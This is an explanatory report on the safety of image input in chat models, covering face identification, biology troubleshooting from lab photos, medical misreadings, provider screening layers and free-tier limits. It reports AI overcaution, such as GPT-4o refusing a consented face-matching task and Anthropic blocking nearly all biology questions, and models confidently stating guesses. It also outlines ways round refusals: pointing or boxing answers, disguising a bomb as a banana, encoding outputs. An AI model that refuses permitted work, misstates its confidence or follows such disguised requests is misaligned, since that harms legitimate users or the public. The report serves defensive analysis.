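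Models may also refuse when the user already knows the person. *MMPB* (2025) tests personalisation, in which a user gives the model a labelled photo of someone and then asks whether that person appears in another picture. GPT-4o sometimes replied "Unknown" instead of yes or no. When the researchers asked why, it replied that its developers had trained it to avoid recognising faces, cited European law, and claimed that examples in the prompt could not bypass the safeguard. This explanation is plausible, but it is weak evidence of the real cause because a model has no reliable access to the reasons for its training. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, changing the prompt overcame at least GPT-4o's reluctance to locate photos.

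*MultiPriv* (2025) tests whether models can re-identify individuals and link details about them. It counts any attempt to answer as a failure to refuse, even if the answer is wrong. That suits the purpose, since wrong names also do harm, but it means that the refusal rate doesn't show how many people a model can identify. Accuracy alone would also be misleading, because a model that guessed names freely and got them all wrong would look safe.

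### Describing a face and guessing about a person

A model can say a lot about someone in a photo without naming them. Some statements describe visible features, such as grey hair, round glasses, a broad smile or a headscarf, and anyone looking at the photo could check them. Others go beyond the picture, such as that a woman in a headscarf holds certain political views or that a man looks dishonest. In 2023, OpenAI called these ungrounded inferences, meaning conclusions that neither the image nor the user's text supports.

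Some statements, such as an estimated age or "she looks upset", are partly description and partly guesswork. A headscarf is some evidence about religion, but women also wear headscarves for other reasons. A useful test is whether the picture could show that the statement is wrong. No photo can show whether a person is honest, so a model that answers has to rely on stereotypes from its training data.

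A correct inference can also do harm, because someone photographed by a stranger may have good reasons to keep their religion, ethnic origin or sexuality private. Location can reveal these things indirectly, for example when a photo shows a person outside a particular place of worship. Yang and colleagues suggest extending their approach to inferences about age and sex, so that a test could separate appropriate uses from intrusive ones.

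Models refuse many requests of this kind, but social-bias tests by Shayegani and colleagues showed that they refuse much less often when asked to answer by pointing. Marking someone in a picture as a drug user makes the same unfounded claim as saying that the person is one.

### The case for describing faces to blind users

Blind people were among the first to object that caution about faces had gone too far. Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind users with sighted volunteers, began working with OpenAI in 2023 on a tool that describes photos. Its testers wanted to know what faces looked like, including their own and those of people they met or came across in social media posts. When a model refuses to describe faces, blind users miss information that sighted people get by looking around or in a mirror.

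OpenAI accepted much of this argument in the GPT-4V system card. It said it was designing safeguards to let Be My Eyes describe faces without naming anyone, and hoped eventually to find a way for blind users to identify people as sighted people do. It listed privacy, laws on facial data and the risk of biased descriptions as obstacles.

The accessibility argument is very strong for describing people, because saying that someone has a beard and is smiling reveals nothing that the people nearby can't see. It is weaker for naming strangers, because sighted people can't do that either. They recognise people they already know, so the closest equivalent for a blind user would be a tool that recognises friends and relatives from photos those people have agreed to supply, and doesn't name anyone else.

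This is almost exactly the task on which GPT-4o answered "Unknown" in *MMPB*. Refusing protects hardly anyone if the sister in the reference photo has consented, and it leaves her brother unable to tell whether she is in the picture. The over-refusal that an attached image can cause may also affect blind users more than others, because so many of their questions include an image.

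## Laboratory and medical advice from photographs

Image input also lets people ask for help with practical work. Most of these requests are harmless, but image input could help someone trying to make a biological weapon work out why their experiments keep failing. Honest users could be harmed if the model misreads a photo of a rash or a medicine bottle and they act on its answer.

### What a beginner can't describe

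Much of what skilled workers know is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. A baker can often tell what went wrong with a failed loaf by looking at it. A beginner might describe the same loaf as "too dense" and leave out the detail that matters, because recognizing it takes experience. A photo includes that detail even if the beginner didn't notice it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that non-experts may struggle to follow a written protocol in the laboratory, and that a model that can interpret pictures could help them work out what went wrong. The institute wrote questions about problems novices run into, each with a picture and wording a novice might use. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three sets of these questions. Earlier models gave much worse advice than a PhD student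 in a relevant laboratory could, but in mid-2025 models outperformed the experts for the first time. The institute does not name the models and withholds details of the tasks to prevent misuse.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Anthropic and OpenAI both use the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure this kind of troubleshooting. OpenAI describes it as 322 questions that PhD-level virologists wrote and reviewed. Each question presents a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would succeed about once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten.

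Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1% on the test. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except chat models and colleagues.

The scoring makes differences in knowledge look larger than they are. If someone judges each statement correctly with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of getting a question with $n$ statements right is $q^n$. With six statements, a score of 22% corresponds to being right about 78% of the time on each statement, and a score of 58% to about 91%. That is still a big gap, but it doesn't mean the model knows nearly three times as much virology as the experts.

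Models had passed the expert average by 2025, when the test's creators reported that the leading model outperformed 94% of the virologists, even on questions in the virologists' own specialities. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a small online tracker, lists a score of 48% for Claude Opus 4.5. The table gives scores from 2026 system cards. Anthropic uses the names Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 for the models behind Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 when they run without the safeguards that general users get.

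| Model | System card | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Fable 5, June | 47 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Fable 5, June | 57 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Fable 5, June | 56 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Opus 5, July | 59 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, September | 56 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Fable 5.1, September | 58 |

The top five scores are too close to rank. With 322 questions, a score near 57% has a margin of error of about five points either way. Two models also switched order when Anthropic updated its version of the test for the Fable 5.1 card. Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55%, and Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%.

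Refusals also make the scores harder to interpret. For the Fable 5 card, Anthropic tested an earlier version of the model with its safety training removed, so the 56% reflects the model's ability rather than the answers a Fable 5 user would get. OpenAI tested Astra with its refusals in place, then calculated an upper bound of 63.1% by counting every refusal as a correct answer.

Open-weight models now reach expert-level scores, as do models that providers host. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that Code World Model, an open-weight model built for programming, scored about the same as human experts on VCT, and at or below the level of other open models.

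### From a high score to a working experiment

VCT scores show that a model can recognise good advice in a list, which is easier than writing the advice. Astra's results on another test suggest that this difference matters. When OpenAI asked it to explain in its own words how to fix flawed laboratory protocols, Astra scored 41%, or 45% with refusals counted as correct. Both scores are below OpenAI's threshold of 54%, which the top fifth of 19 PhD scientists reached. The two tests also cover different subjects, so the format may not explain the whole difference in scores.

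Chat models help beginners with written tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave VCT questions to people without a scientific background, who scored 27.7% with chat models and 5.1% with only the internet. Experts scored 22.2%. Only ten people took part in this part of the study, switching between the two conditions from task to task, but the gap is very large. The UK AI Security Institute also found that non-experts' odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure were 4.7 times as high with a model as with the internet alone.

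In a real laboratory the benefit was much smaller. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model the production of a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with chat models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

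This result is reassuring but not conclusive. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Its margin of error runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues afterwards added an analysis that pooled all five tasks, and estimated that chat models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4. People with chat models also got further in 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The trial ended in August 2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

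Virologists wrote the VCT questions in precise technical terms, but Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. Anthropic's testers similarly found that people who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1's recommendations were more likely to catch its errors, while others tended to carry them forward. Some of the quantities the model gave turned out to be guesses.

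### Materials, manual skill and persistence

VCT contains no physical work, so it can't measure whether someone could obtain materials and equipment, handle them properly or keep going after months of failure. Even the trial covers only part of this, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks. They also paid the participants by the hour, which probably helped them persist.

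Help with only one step of a project may not be enough for a novice to finish it. Suppose, for illustration, that a project has ten steps and a novice has a 60% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Raising the chance of success to 90% on one step increases this only to 0.9%, but raising it to 80% on every step increases it to 11%. Troubleshooting from photos is worrying because it could help at many steps and makes a failed attempt more useful for the next one.

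VCT also does not measure how well a model persists at a task on its own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a harmless protein-design project that the model had to plan and carry out alone within 24 hours. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. One run of Opus 5 delivered 17, and another delivered none. Opus 5 did worse on this project despite scoring slightly higher than Mythos 5 on VCT, although three runs are very few.

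The two companies nevertheless treat their models as possibly able to help a novice build a known weapon. OpenAI calls this a precaution and says further laboratory trials might change its conclusion. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident either way. In its test of Mythos 5, five teams drew up plans for a catastrophic biological attack, and all the plans had critical gaps. Precaution seems right when the possible harm is so great, but a VCT score alone is weak evidence that a beginner could succeed.

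### How much the images contribute

None of these results shows how much the images contribute. Only some VCT questions include a picture, and the system cards report a single score for all the questions. The UK AI Security Institute's picture questions have no text-only baseline. Its comparison with experts shows that models answer questions about photos well, but they might have done as well with a careful written description.

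In the trial, about 60% of the participants with chat models uploaded images, but those who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, the one task with enough successes to analyse. Photos may still have helped, since people whose cells were dying may have uploaded more of them. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single chat model. This fits the idea that practical skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading, but it is not evidence about whether having a model interpret photos helps.

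The claim that image input makes weapons easier to build is plausible but will remain unproven until someone tests it directly. Researchers could give a model the same laboratory problem as a photo, a novice's description and an expert's description. The difference between the results for the first two would show what the photo adds for a novice. Researchers could also run a trial in which all participants use chat models but only a randomly chosen group may upload images.

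### When an honest user trusts a wrong answer

A model's mistakes in reading photos can slow down a weapons maker, but they can also seriously hurt someone who asks about a mole, a pill or a wild plant. A photo leaves out much of what a doctor would use, such as how a lump feels or how long it has been there. Small print on a medicine bottle may become illegible when the service shrinks the image, and one misread digit can change a dose. A false alarm usually causes worry and perhaps an unnecessary appointment, but false reassurance is worse because the user may stop looking for help.

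OpenAI acknowledged these problems when it launched GPT-4V in 2023. Its system card reported that the model read medical images inconsistently and could answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly another. Be My Eyes warned its users not to rely on the tool to read prescriptions or check ingredients for allergens. Models have improved greatly since then, and providers now expect people to ask about their health. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, lists interpreting lab results and understanding symptoms among the everyday questions that its safeguards should interrupt less often.

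Better models can still be overconfident. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases of Opus 5 confidently giving answers it was unsure about. Opus 5 also made up facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8, even though it was more accurate overall. Accuracy and made-up facts can both increase if a model attempts more of the questions that an earlier one would have declined to answer.

Users pick up some of this confidence. In the study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, people who had chat models and said they were 100% sure of an answer were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for people with only the internet. Chat models therefore improved people's judgment but still left them overconfident. These were difficult biology questions, so the error rate for a photo of a rash or a pill could be very different.

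Even a low error rate can be dangerous if people rely on a model repeatedly. Suppose that one in ten of the plants a forager photographs is poisonous, and that a model wrongly calls 5% of the poisonous ones safe and correctly calls 90% of the harmless ones safe. The chance that a plant it calls safe is poisonous is then

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.05}{0.1 \times 0.05 + 0.9 \times 0.9} \approx 0.6\%$$

A small risk per plant adds up, so someone who ate 100 different plants based on the model's answers would have about a 46% chance of eating at least one poisonous one. These figures are invented, and real errors would be concentrated among plants that look alike. It is reasonable to use a model for ideas about what a plant might be, but not to decide whether to eat it.

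Requests are safest when the user can check the answer. If a model transcribes the warning on a bottle, a sighted user can compare it with the label. Users cannot check a diagnosis this way, and a blind user may not be able to check the label either.

### Why a free user may get different advice

The scores above mostly come from a developer's best model, often tested without its safeguards. A free user may get a smaller or older model, or one that spends less time reasoning. The Michael Dukakis Institute (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to offer GPT-6 Astra first to selected organisations and then to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users, a list that omits the free plan.

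The model can also change during a conversation. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a restricted biology request in Anthropic's apps, a Claude Opus model answers instead and the app tells the user. At launch the replacement was Opus 4.8, which scored 47% on VCT. By August it was Opus 5, which scored 59%, so by this measure the replacement is no weaker than Mythos 5. But Opus 5 has its own safeguards and may refuse questions that the tested version answered.

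A weaker free model probably gives an attacker less help with weapons, but it probably also makes more mistakes on medical questions. The people most likely to rely on a free chatbot may include those who can't afford to see a doctor.

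## How providers screen images and answers

A hosted chat service can supplement the model's own refusals by checking an image before the model reads it, checking the answer before the user receives it, and reviewing the account afterwards. OpenAI combined several of these checks when it launched GPT-4V.

### What GPT-4V had in 2023

OpenAI gave the model extra safety training meant to teach it to refuse requests in which the text and the picture are harmless separately but harmful together. The company took harmful requests from its text-only training data and had GPT-4 pick the two most harmful short phrases in each. It then replaced each phrase with a picture from the web, and human reviewers removed poor examples.

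After this training, GPT-4V refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice and 100% of requests for ungrounded inferences, such as guessing a stranger's personality from a photo. Some of OpenAI's tests used the same kind of substitution as the training, so the model may have refused less often when images conveyed harmful content in other ways.

OpenAI used a separate filter for text inside images. Optical character recognition (OCR) software converted any words in the image to typed text, and a moderation system then scored them for harmful content. OpenAI also scored the typed prompt. In a test with screenshots of harmful text requests, the model's training and OpenAI's refusal system together produced a 100% refusal rate, the company's internal target. OpenAI also screened for explicit uploads, as it already did for its image generator DALL·E.

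### Which safeguards cover uploaded photos

Providers now describe more layers than this, but many of the descriptions cover image generation or text rather than a chat model interpreting a photo. The table shows what OpenAI and Anthropic have documented.

| Safeguard | Company | Documented for |
|---|---|---|
| Matching against known abuse images | OpenAI | Uploads, including images that users ask ChatGPT to describe |
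| Classifier for new abuse images | OpenAI | The same uploads |
| Moderation of text found in images | OpenAI | Image understanding, in 2023 |
| Trained refusals | OpenAI | Image understanding |
| Monitor that checks both inputs and outputs | OpenAI | Image generation and editing |
| Classifiers that pass requests to a weaker model | Anthropic | Requests and answers, with no mention of images |
| Bans and reports to authorities | OpenAI | Uploads and requests involving child sexual abuse |

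A company may well not disclose everywhere it uses a safeguard, partly because details help attackers. But users and researchers can't assume it uses the safeguard anywhere it hasn't said so.

### Known abuse images

The best-documented checks on uploads screen for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal to possess in most countries. Even a chat model that only describes images needs these checks. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) reports that some users upload CSAM and ask the model to describe it in detail, or use it in sexual roleplay.

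OpenAI compares uploads with a list of digital fingerprints, called hashes, of images that people have confirmed as abuse. Some of the hashes come from its own child safety team and others from Thorn, a nonprofit that builds detection tools. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Build with child safety in mind*, explains that a perceptual hash describes the general appearance of a picture, so it still matches after someone resizes or compresses the file. An ordinary hash would be of little use here because changing a single pixel changes the whole hash.

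Suppose each fingerprint consists of 256 ones and zeros, and the service treats two images as the same if their fingerprints differ in at most 30 places. A compressed copy might differ from the original in five places. Two unrelated fingerprints would differ in about 128 places if they were random, and the chance of their differing in 30 or fewer would be practically zero. Real pictures aren't random, but a well-chosen limit still produces few false matches. The service needs to store only the fingerprints of abuse images, not the images.

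Hash matching can't find an image that nobody has added to the list. This gap is growing because sexual extortion and generative AI both produce new material, according to *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) from ROOST, a nonprofit that builds free safety software.

### New abuse images

To find new abuse material, a provider needs a classifier that estimates from the picture itself how likely it is to show abuse. In 2025 OpenAI was using one made by Thorn on content users uploaded. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced its own classifier in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, and it offers this classifier free to vetted organisations. The classifier gives each image risk scores and separately signals whether the material may be AI-generated, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image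 classifier and ChatGPT warnings*.

OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives the company's estimates that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images, find roughly the same number of abusive ones, and be about twice as likely to be correct each time it flagged an image. The last figure follows from the first two, since finding the same number of abusive images among 52% as many flags makes each flag 1/0.52, or 1.9, times as likely to be correct. The new classifier would save reviewers a great deal of work without finding more abuse.

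The classifier also misses abuse images of Black children far more often than those of other children. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report that its main signal caught 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. Its miss rate for Black children was therefore 38.7%, about 2.5 to 4 times the rate for the other groups. If the test images are representative, this is a serious failure. Other developers' classifiers may be no better, but outsiders can't tell because those developers don't publish comparable figures.

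ROOST notes that the classifier was also weaker on the youngest children and that OpenAI had not tested it on video. The moderation company SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of drawings and animations that sexualise children.

The law makes this kind of testing unusually hard. In the United States, a company may not probe its own models for weaknesses using abuse images, even simulated ones. OpenAI could train and evaluate its classifier on real cases only because it worked with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that receives reports of such material. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) states that organisations routinely give up on child-safety tools because they can't evaluate them. It is therefore valuable that OpenAI published its figures, including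 the bad ones.

### Text filters and the model's refusal

For most other harms, the provider has to judge requests that are often harmless in one context and harmful in another. The simplest case is a harmful request written in the picture, which the provider can handle by extracting the words with OCR and running them through text moderation. This method misses anything the picture conveys without words. It may also miss a request split between the typed message and the image if the service scores the two parts separately.

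Developers who build products on a chat model have to check what each screening tool covers. OpenAI's Moderation API scores both text and images for several kinds of harm, but its category for sexual content involving minors works only on text. OpenAI tells developers not to substitute it for dedicated detection of abuse images. The company's open-weight safety classifiers also accept only text, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025). A developer could have another model describe a photo and give the description to one of these classifiers, but the description might leave out the detail that makes the request dangerous.

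The model processes the picture, the question and the earlier conversation together, so its refusals can draw on more information than a text filter can, but they are also less predictable. Some models refuse harmless questions when an image is attached, and asking a model to point to something or draw a box around it can get past a refusal that a request for a written answer would have triggered. Refusals can also get worse as models develop. After OpenAI saw the jailbreak resistance of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol decline, it adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A provider that relied only on refusals would have had no other safeguard against the extra failures until it noticed them.

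### Why checking the answer helps

An attacker can disguise a request in many ways. For example, they might replace the bomb in a picture with a banana and ask how to build "the banana". An image filter would detect only fruit, and a text filter only an odd question about it. But if the model infers what the user means and complies, its answer will contain instructions for an explosive. A classifier applied to the answer can detect those instructions without having to interpret the disguised request.

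The attacker can also try to disguise the answer, for example by asking the model to encode it. This is harder, because the model must disguise the answer correctly and the attacker must be able to reverse the disguise. Checking the answer also catches unintended harm, such as a dangerous reply to a harmless question.

The best figures on this kind of check come from image generation. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model first checks whether a request to ChatGPT's image generator breaks OpenAI's policies. If the request passes, a second model, trained to reason about intent and policy, examines all the text and images that would go into the generator, including any photo the user wants to edit. The same model examines the finished picture before the user sees it, and it can block at either point.

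OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts written to produce forbidden images. The table gives the results for the main model as percentages. The last column is the percentage blocked, out of everything that was either blocked or shown as unsafe.

| Type of prompt | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Share of unsafe attempts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4 | 89.1 | 0.52 | 99 |
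| Violence and gore | 83.1 | 16.3 | 0.64 | 96 |
| Abuse | 72.9 | 25.4 | 1.69 | 94 |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9 | 10.2 | 2.86 | 78 |
| All prompts | 77.0 | 21.9 | 1.09 | 95 |

For sexual content, the generator seldom produced a safe picture, so safety depended almost entirely on the blocks. The checks were much less effective on wrongdoing, perhaps because a nude is easier to recognise than a picture that would help with a crime. The wrongdoing percentages are consistent with a set of 245 prompts, which would mean that only seven unsafe images got through, so the 78% is a rough estimate. The overall failure rate was 1.09%, lower than the 1.64% for the previous version, ChatGPT Images 2.0, but the difference was not statistically significant.

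These figures combine blocks before and after generation, so they don't show how much the final check adds. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI defined a measure that separates the layers. It starts with images that a grader has judged, by a consensus of ten judgments, to break the rules. It then counts the share that the image check catches and adds the share that only the prompt check catches:

$$\text{caught by either} = \text{caught by image check} + \text{caught by prompt check only}$$

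Suppose the image check catches 900 of 1,000 forbidden images and the prompt check catches 600. If the two fail independently, the prompt check will catch 60 of the 100 that the image check missed, and 40 will get through. But if the image check also catches 570 of the prompt check's 600, the prompt check adds only 30, and 70 will get through. Checks that tend to miss the same images therefore protect much less than checks with the same catch rates that fail independently. A check on the answer is probably most useful alongside a check on the input, because a disguise that defeats one may not affect the other.

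The same benefit seems likely when a chat model gives a written answer to a question about an uploaded photo, but OpenAI's figures for its image generator don't measure it. Some harmful answers would also look harmless to a checker that saw only the answer. A street address is harmless in most conversations but dangerous when it answers a question about where a stranger lives. The checker therefore needs the photo and the question as well as the answer, and a policy that covers the harm.

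### Passing a request to a weaker model

When a classifier detects a problem, the provider can switch to another model instead of ending the conversation. Anthropic's classifiers check both requests and outputs, and they switch restricted biology requests from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 5. An honest user with a question about a virus may then still get a useful answer. The switch protects against misuse only if the replacement model is less able to help with harmful requests. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less able to help someone make a biological weapon, although the two models' virology scores are similar.

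Anthropic trains the biology classifier from a set of rules, which it calls a constitution, that separate allowed from restricted content. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users, because it believed the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the switch, because the same work can lead to a vaccine or a weapon.

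The 85% figure measures convenience more than safety. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally detects harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement does not include the share of harmful requests that the classifier misses.

Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers work on a similar principle. Anthropic sorts requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to harmless ones such as fixing known bugs. The two middle groups contain work that both attackers and defenders do. Anthropic blocks the riskier of these and a large fraction of the less risky one, which includes identifying people from public sources. It calls this extra blocking a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The classifiers don't cover solving CAPTCHAs.

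Neither of Anthropic's posts mentions image input, so it is unclear whether its classifiers receive images as well as text. If a user uploads a photo of a failed virology experiment and types only "what went wrong?", a classifier that received just the typed words would have nothing to detect. A classifier that checked the output could still catch the reply, since useful advice would have to mention the virology.

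### Why accurate filters still produce many false alarms

Suppose users upload 10 million images, of which 1,000 (1 in 10,000) are harmful. A filter that catches 99% of harmful images and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would catch 990 and miss ten. It would also flag about 100,000 harmless images, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of images that are harmful, $c$ the share of harmful images that the filter catches, and $f$ the share of harmless images that it wrongly flags, then

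$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1-\pi) f}$$

In this example, 990 of the 100,980 flagged images are harmful, or 0.98%. The share is low because harmless images outnumber harmful ones so heavily that even a filter with a small error rate produces many more false alarms than correct flags.

A provider can adjust the filter to catch more or to flag less, but usually not both at once. The next table shows the original filter and two invented alternatives.

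| Filter | Harmful images found | Harmless images flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 990 | about 100,000 | 1.0% |
| Wide margin: catches 99.9%, wrongly flags 5% | 999 | about 500,000 | 0.2% |
| Strict: catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 900 | about 1,000 | 47% |

The wide margin catches nine more harmful images but also flags about 400,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 44,000 for each extra harmful image. That many false alarms would be absurd for mild profanity but could be worthwhile for a weapon that might kill thousands of people, particularly if a false alarm only means that a slightly weaker model answers. By this reasoning, Anthropic's decision to start with a very wide margin and narrow it later makes sense, although it made things difficult for biologists.

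Banning someone is much more serious and needs stronger evidence than a filter like this can give. If the provider banned every user whose image the first filter flagged, it would ban about 100 innocent people for each guilty one, assuming one image per person. Bans therefore need a second check, which should include a human reviewer for the most serious accusations. At 30 seconds an image, reviewing all 101,000 flags would take about 840 hours, or 105 eight-hour working days. Reviewing the strict filter's flags would take 16 hours, but that filter would miss 100 harmful images instead of ten.

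An automated second check can reduce the work. If it were as accurate as the first filter and made independent errors, it would keep flags on about 980 of the 990 harmful images and only 1,000 of the 100,000 harmless ones, so nearly half the remaining flags would be correct. In practice, classifiers often misclassify the same images, so the gain would be smaller.

The share of correct flags also depends on how common harmful images are among those the filter checks. In a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless images, 99% of the same filter's flags would be correct, compared with 1% in the example above. According to ROOST, OpenAI's documentation for its abuse-image classifier explains why results on a test set can differ so much from results on real traffic. Human reviewers at fal, a company that hosts image and video generators, confirmed 72% of that classifier's high-confidence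 flags as new abuse material. If only 1 in 10,000 images were harmful, a filter that caught 99% of them could reach 72% only by wrongly flagging no more than about one harmless image in 26,000. Either the high-confidence setting is very strict, or abuse images were more common in fal's traffic than in the example, or both, so another service might not get the same percentage.

Users' complaints about blocking can be justified even when a provider truthfully calls its filter 99% accurate. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless photos, someone who uploads 20 a week would have about ten flagged in a year. In practice, false alarms fall mostly on people whose ordinary photos resemble forbidden material, such as a doctor with clinical photos or a parent with a picture of a child in the bath. An average error rate therefore understates how often these people are wrongly flagged.

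### Human review and account penalties

Some misuse is visible only across many conversations, so providers also review accounts' past activity. For ChatGPT's image generator, OpenAI uses reasoning models and human reviewers to look for patterns of biological misuse, and it suspends some of the accounts involved. This review can connect questions that look harmless individually, but it happens too late to block the first harmful answer, and someone who spreads the questions over several accounts may avoid it.

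OpenAI's child abuse experts review content only after a classifier has flagged it. This protects most users' privacy and limits the reviewers' exposure to disturbing images, but content the classifier misses goes unnoticed unless someone reports it. The company stresses that people must still review the results of its new classifier, according to UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material*, and it won't give the tool to individual developers who lack training in such reviews.

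In 2025, OpenAI said it immediately banned accounts that uploaded or requested abuse material. It also looks for banned users who return with new accounts. When the offender is using another company's app built on OpenAI's models, OpenAI notifies the developer, and it bans developers who don't deal with a persistent problem. Developers can send a coded identifier for each user with every request, so that one person's misuse is less likely to interrupt service for everyone else.

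The November 2026 tools add a milder first step for people who try to find abusive material through ChatGPT. OpenAI shows them a warning that explains the harm and directs them to specialist help. It also removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours, although the support remains available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure and a report to the authorities. Starting with a milder step is sensible when some flags are wrong, because a day's pause does less damage than a ban. The pause would still distress an abuse survivor or a worried parent whose question the system had misunderstood.

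### Reports to authorities

In its 2025 post, OpenAI said that it reports every instance of child sexual abuse material, including uploads and requests, to NCMEC. It sends further reports when there is evidence that abuse is continuing. Investigators need to identify the suspect and the right jurisdiction, so OpenAI advises developers to include as much information as possible. NCMEC's form has fields for details such as internet addresses and device identifiers. An image without account information may leave the police with little to investigate.

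OpenAI has also joined Lantern, a programme in which technology companies share warning signs of child exploitation. These can help a company notice when someone banned from another service moves to its own.

A small group of companies sends the overwhelming majority of reports to NCMEC, and thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing, according to ROOST. Many lack the staff and software to review flagged images. ROOST's free review tool, Coop, now works with OpenAI's classifier and can send reports to NCMEC. If more companies use such tools, the number of reports may rise even if the amount of abuse stays the same.

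## What free users get and on what terms

Users can now send photos to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for free. Each company limits these uploads differently, and OpenAI and Google reserve their newest models for subscribers.

### How image input became free

Bing Chat and Bard offered image input for free before ChatGPT offered it to paying users. Anthropic included it in the free version of Claude in March 2024, and OpenAI brought it to free ChatGPT accounts that May with GPT-4o. Some services took longer to let free users upload documents. Free Gemini users could already send pictures from their camera or gallery when Google opened document uploads to them in February 2025, according to 9to5Google's *Google rolling out file upload, analysis for free Gemini tier* (2025).

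OpenAI presented the 2024 change as part of its mission to make AI widely available. Commercial motives probably mattered too. It is hard to charge for a feature that rivals give away, and a provider can show free users adverts, train models on their data and later sell them subscriptions.

Every image a user uploads costs money to process, which helps explain why providers ration uploads. Anthropic charges developers half a cent for a typical picture on Claude Opus 5.5. At that price, three pictures a day would cost about 45 cents a month per user, not counting the model's reply, or $45 million a month for 100 million users. Free users mostly get cheaper models, so the real cost is probably much lower.

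### The free tiers in late 2026

The table compares the free versions of the three services for personal accounts. The ChatGPT details come from help pages that OpenAI updated between October and early December 2026. Google's plan page dates from mid-November, but some of its help pages are undated. Anthropic's guide to free usage dates from 2025.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
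| Image uploads | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model | GPT-5.6 Luna | Flash-Lite | Not named in the guide |
| Upload limit | 3 files a day | No daily figure; up to 10 files per prompt | No daily figure; up to 20 files per chat |
| Largest image | 20 MB | 100 MB | 500 MB |
| At the limit | Wait or upgrade; text chat continues | Wait or upgrade | Wait for the five-hour reset or upgrade |
| Sign-in for uploads | Not needed on the mobile web | Needed | Needed |
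| Minimum age | 13, with a parent's permission under 18 | 13, or the local minimum | 18 |

ChatGPT is the only one of the three with a published daily upload limit. OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* lists three file uploads a day for free users and up to 80 every three hours on other plans, which works out to at most 640 a day. OpenAI may lower both limits at busy times. Failed uploads can count towards the limit, and ChatGPT doesn't show how many uploads are left.

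Three uploads a day is very few for anyone who relies on the feature. Photographing both sides of a letter and its envelope would use them all, and a blind user could easily need more than that in a morning. Typed conversation is much less restricted, because OpenAI removed the cap on everyday text messages for free users in August 2026. It kept separate limits for uploads, image creation and data analysis, and according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, a user who reaches one of these limits has to wait for that tool to reset.

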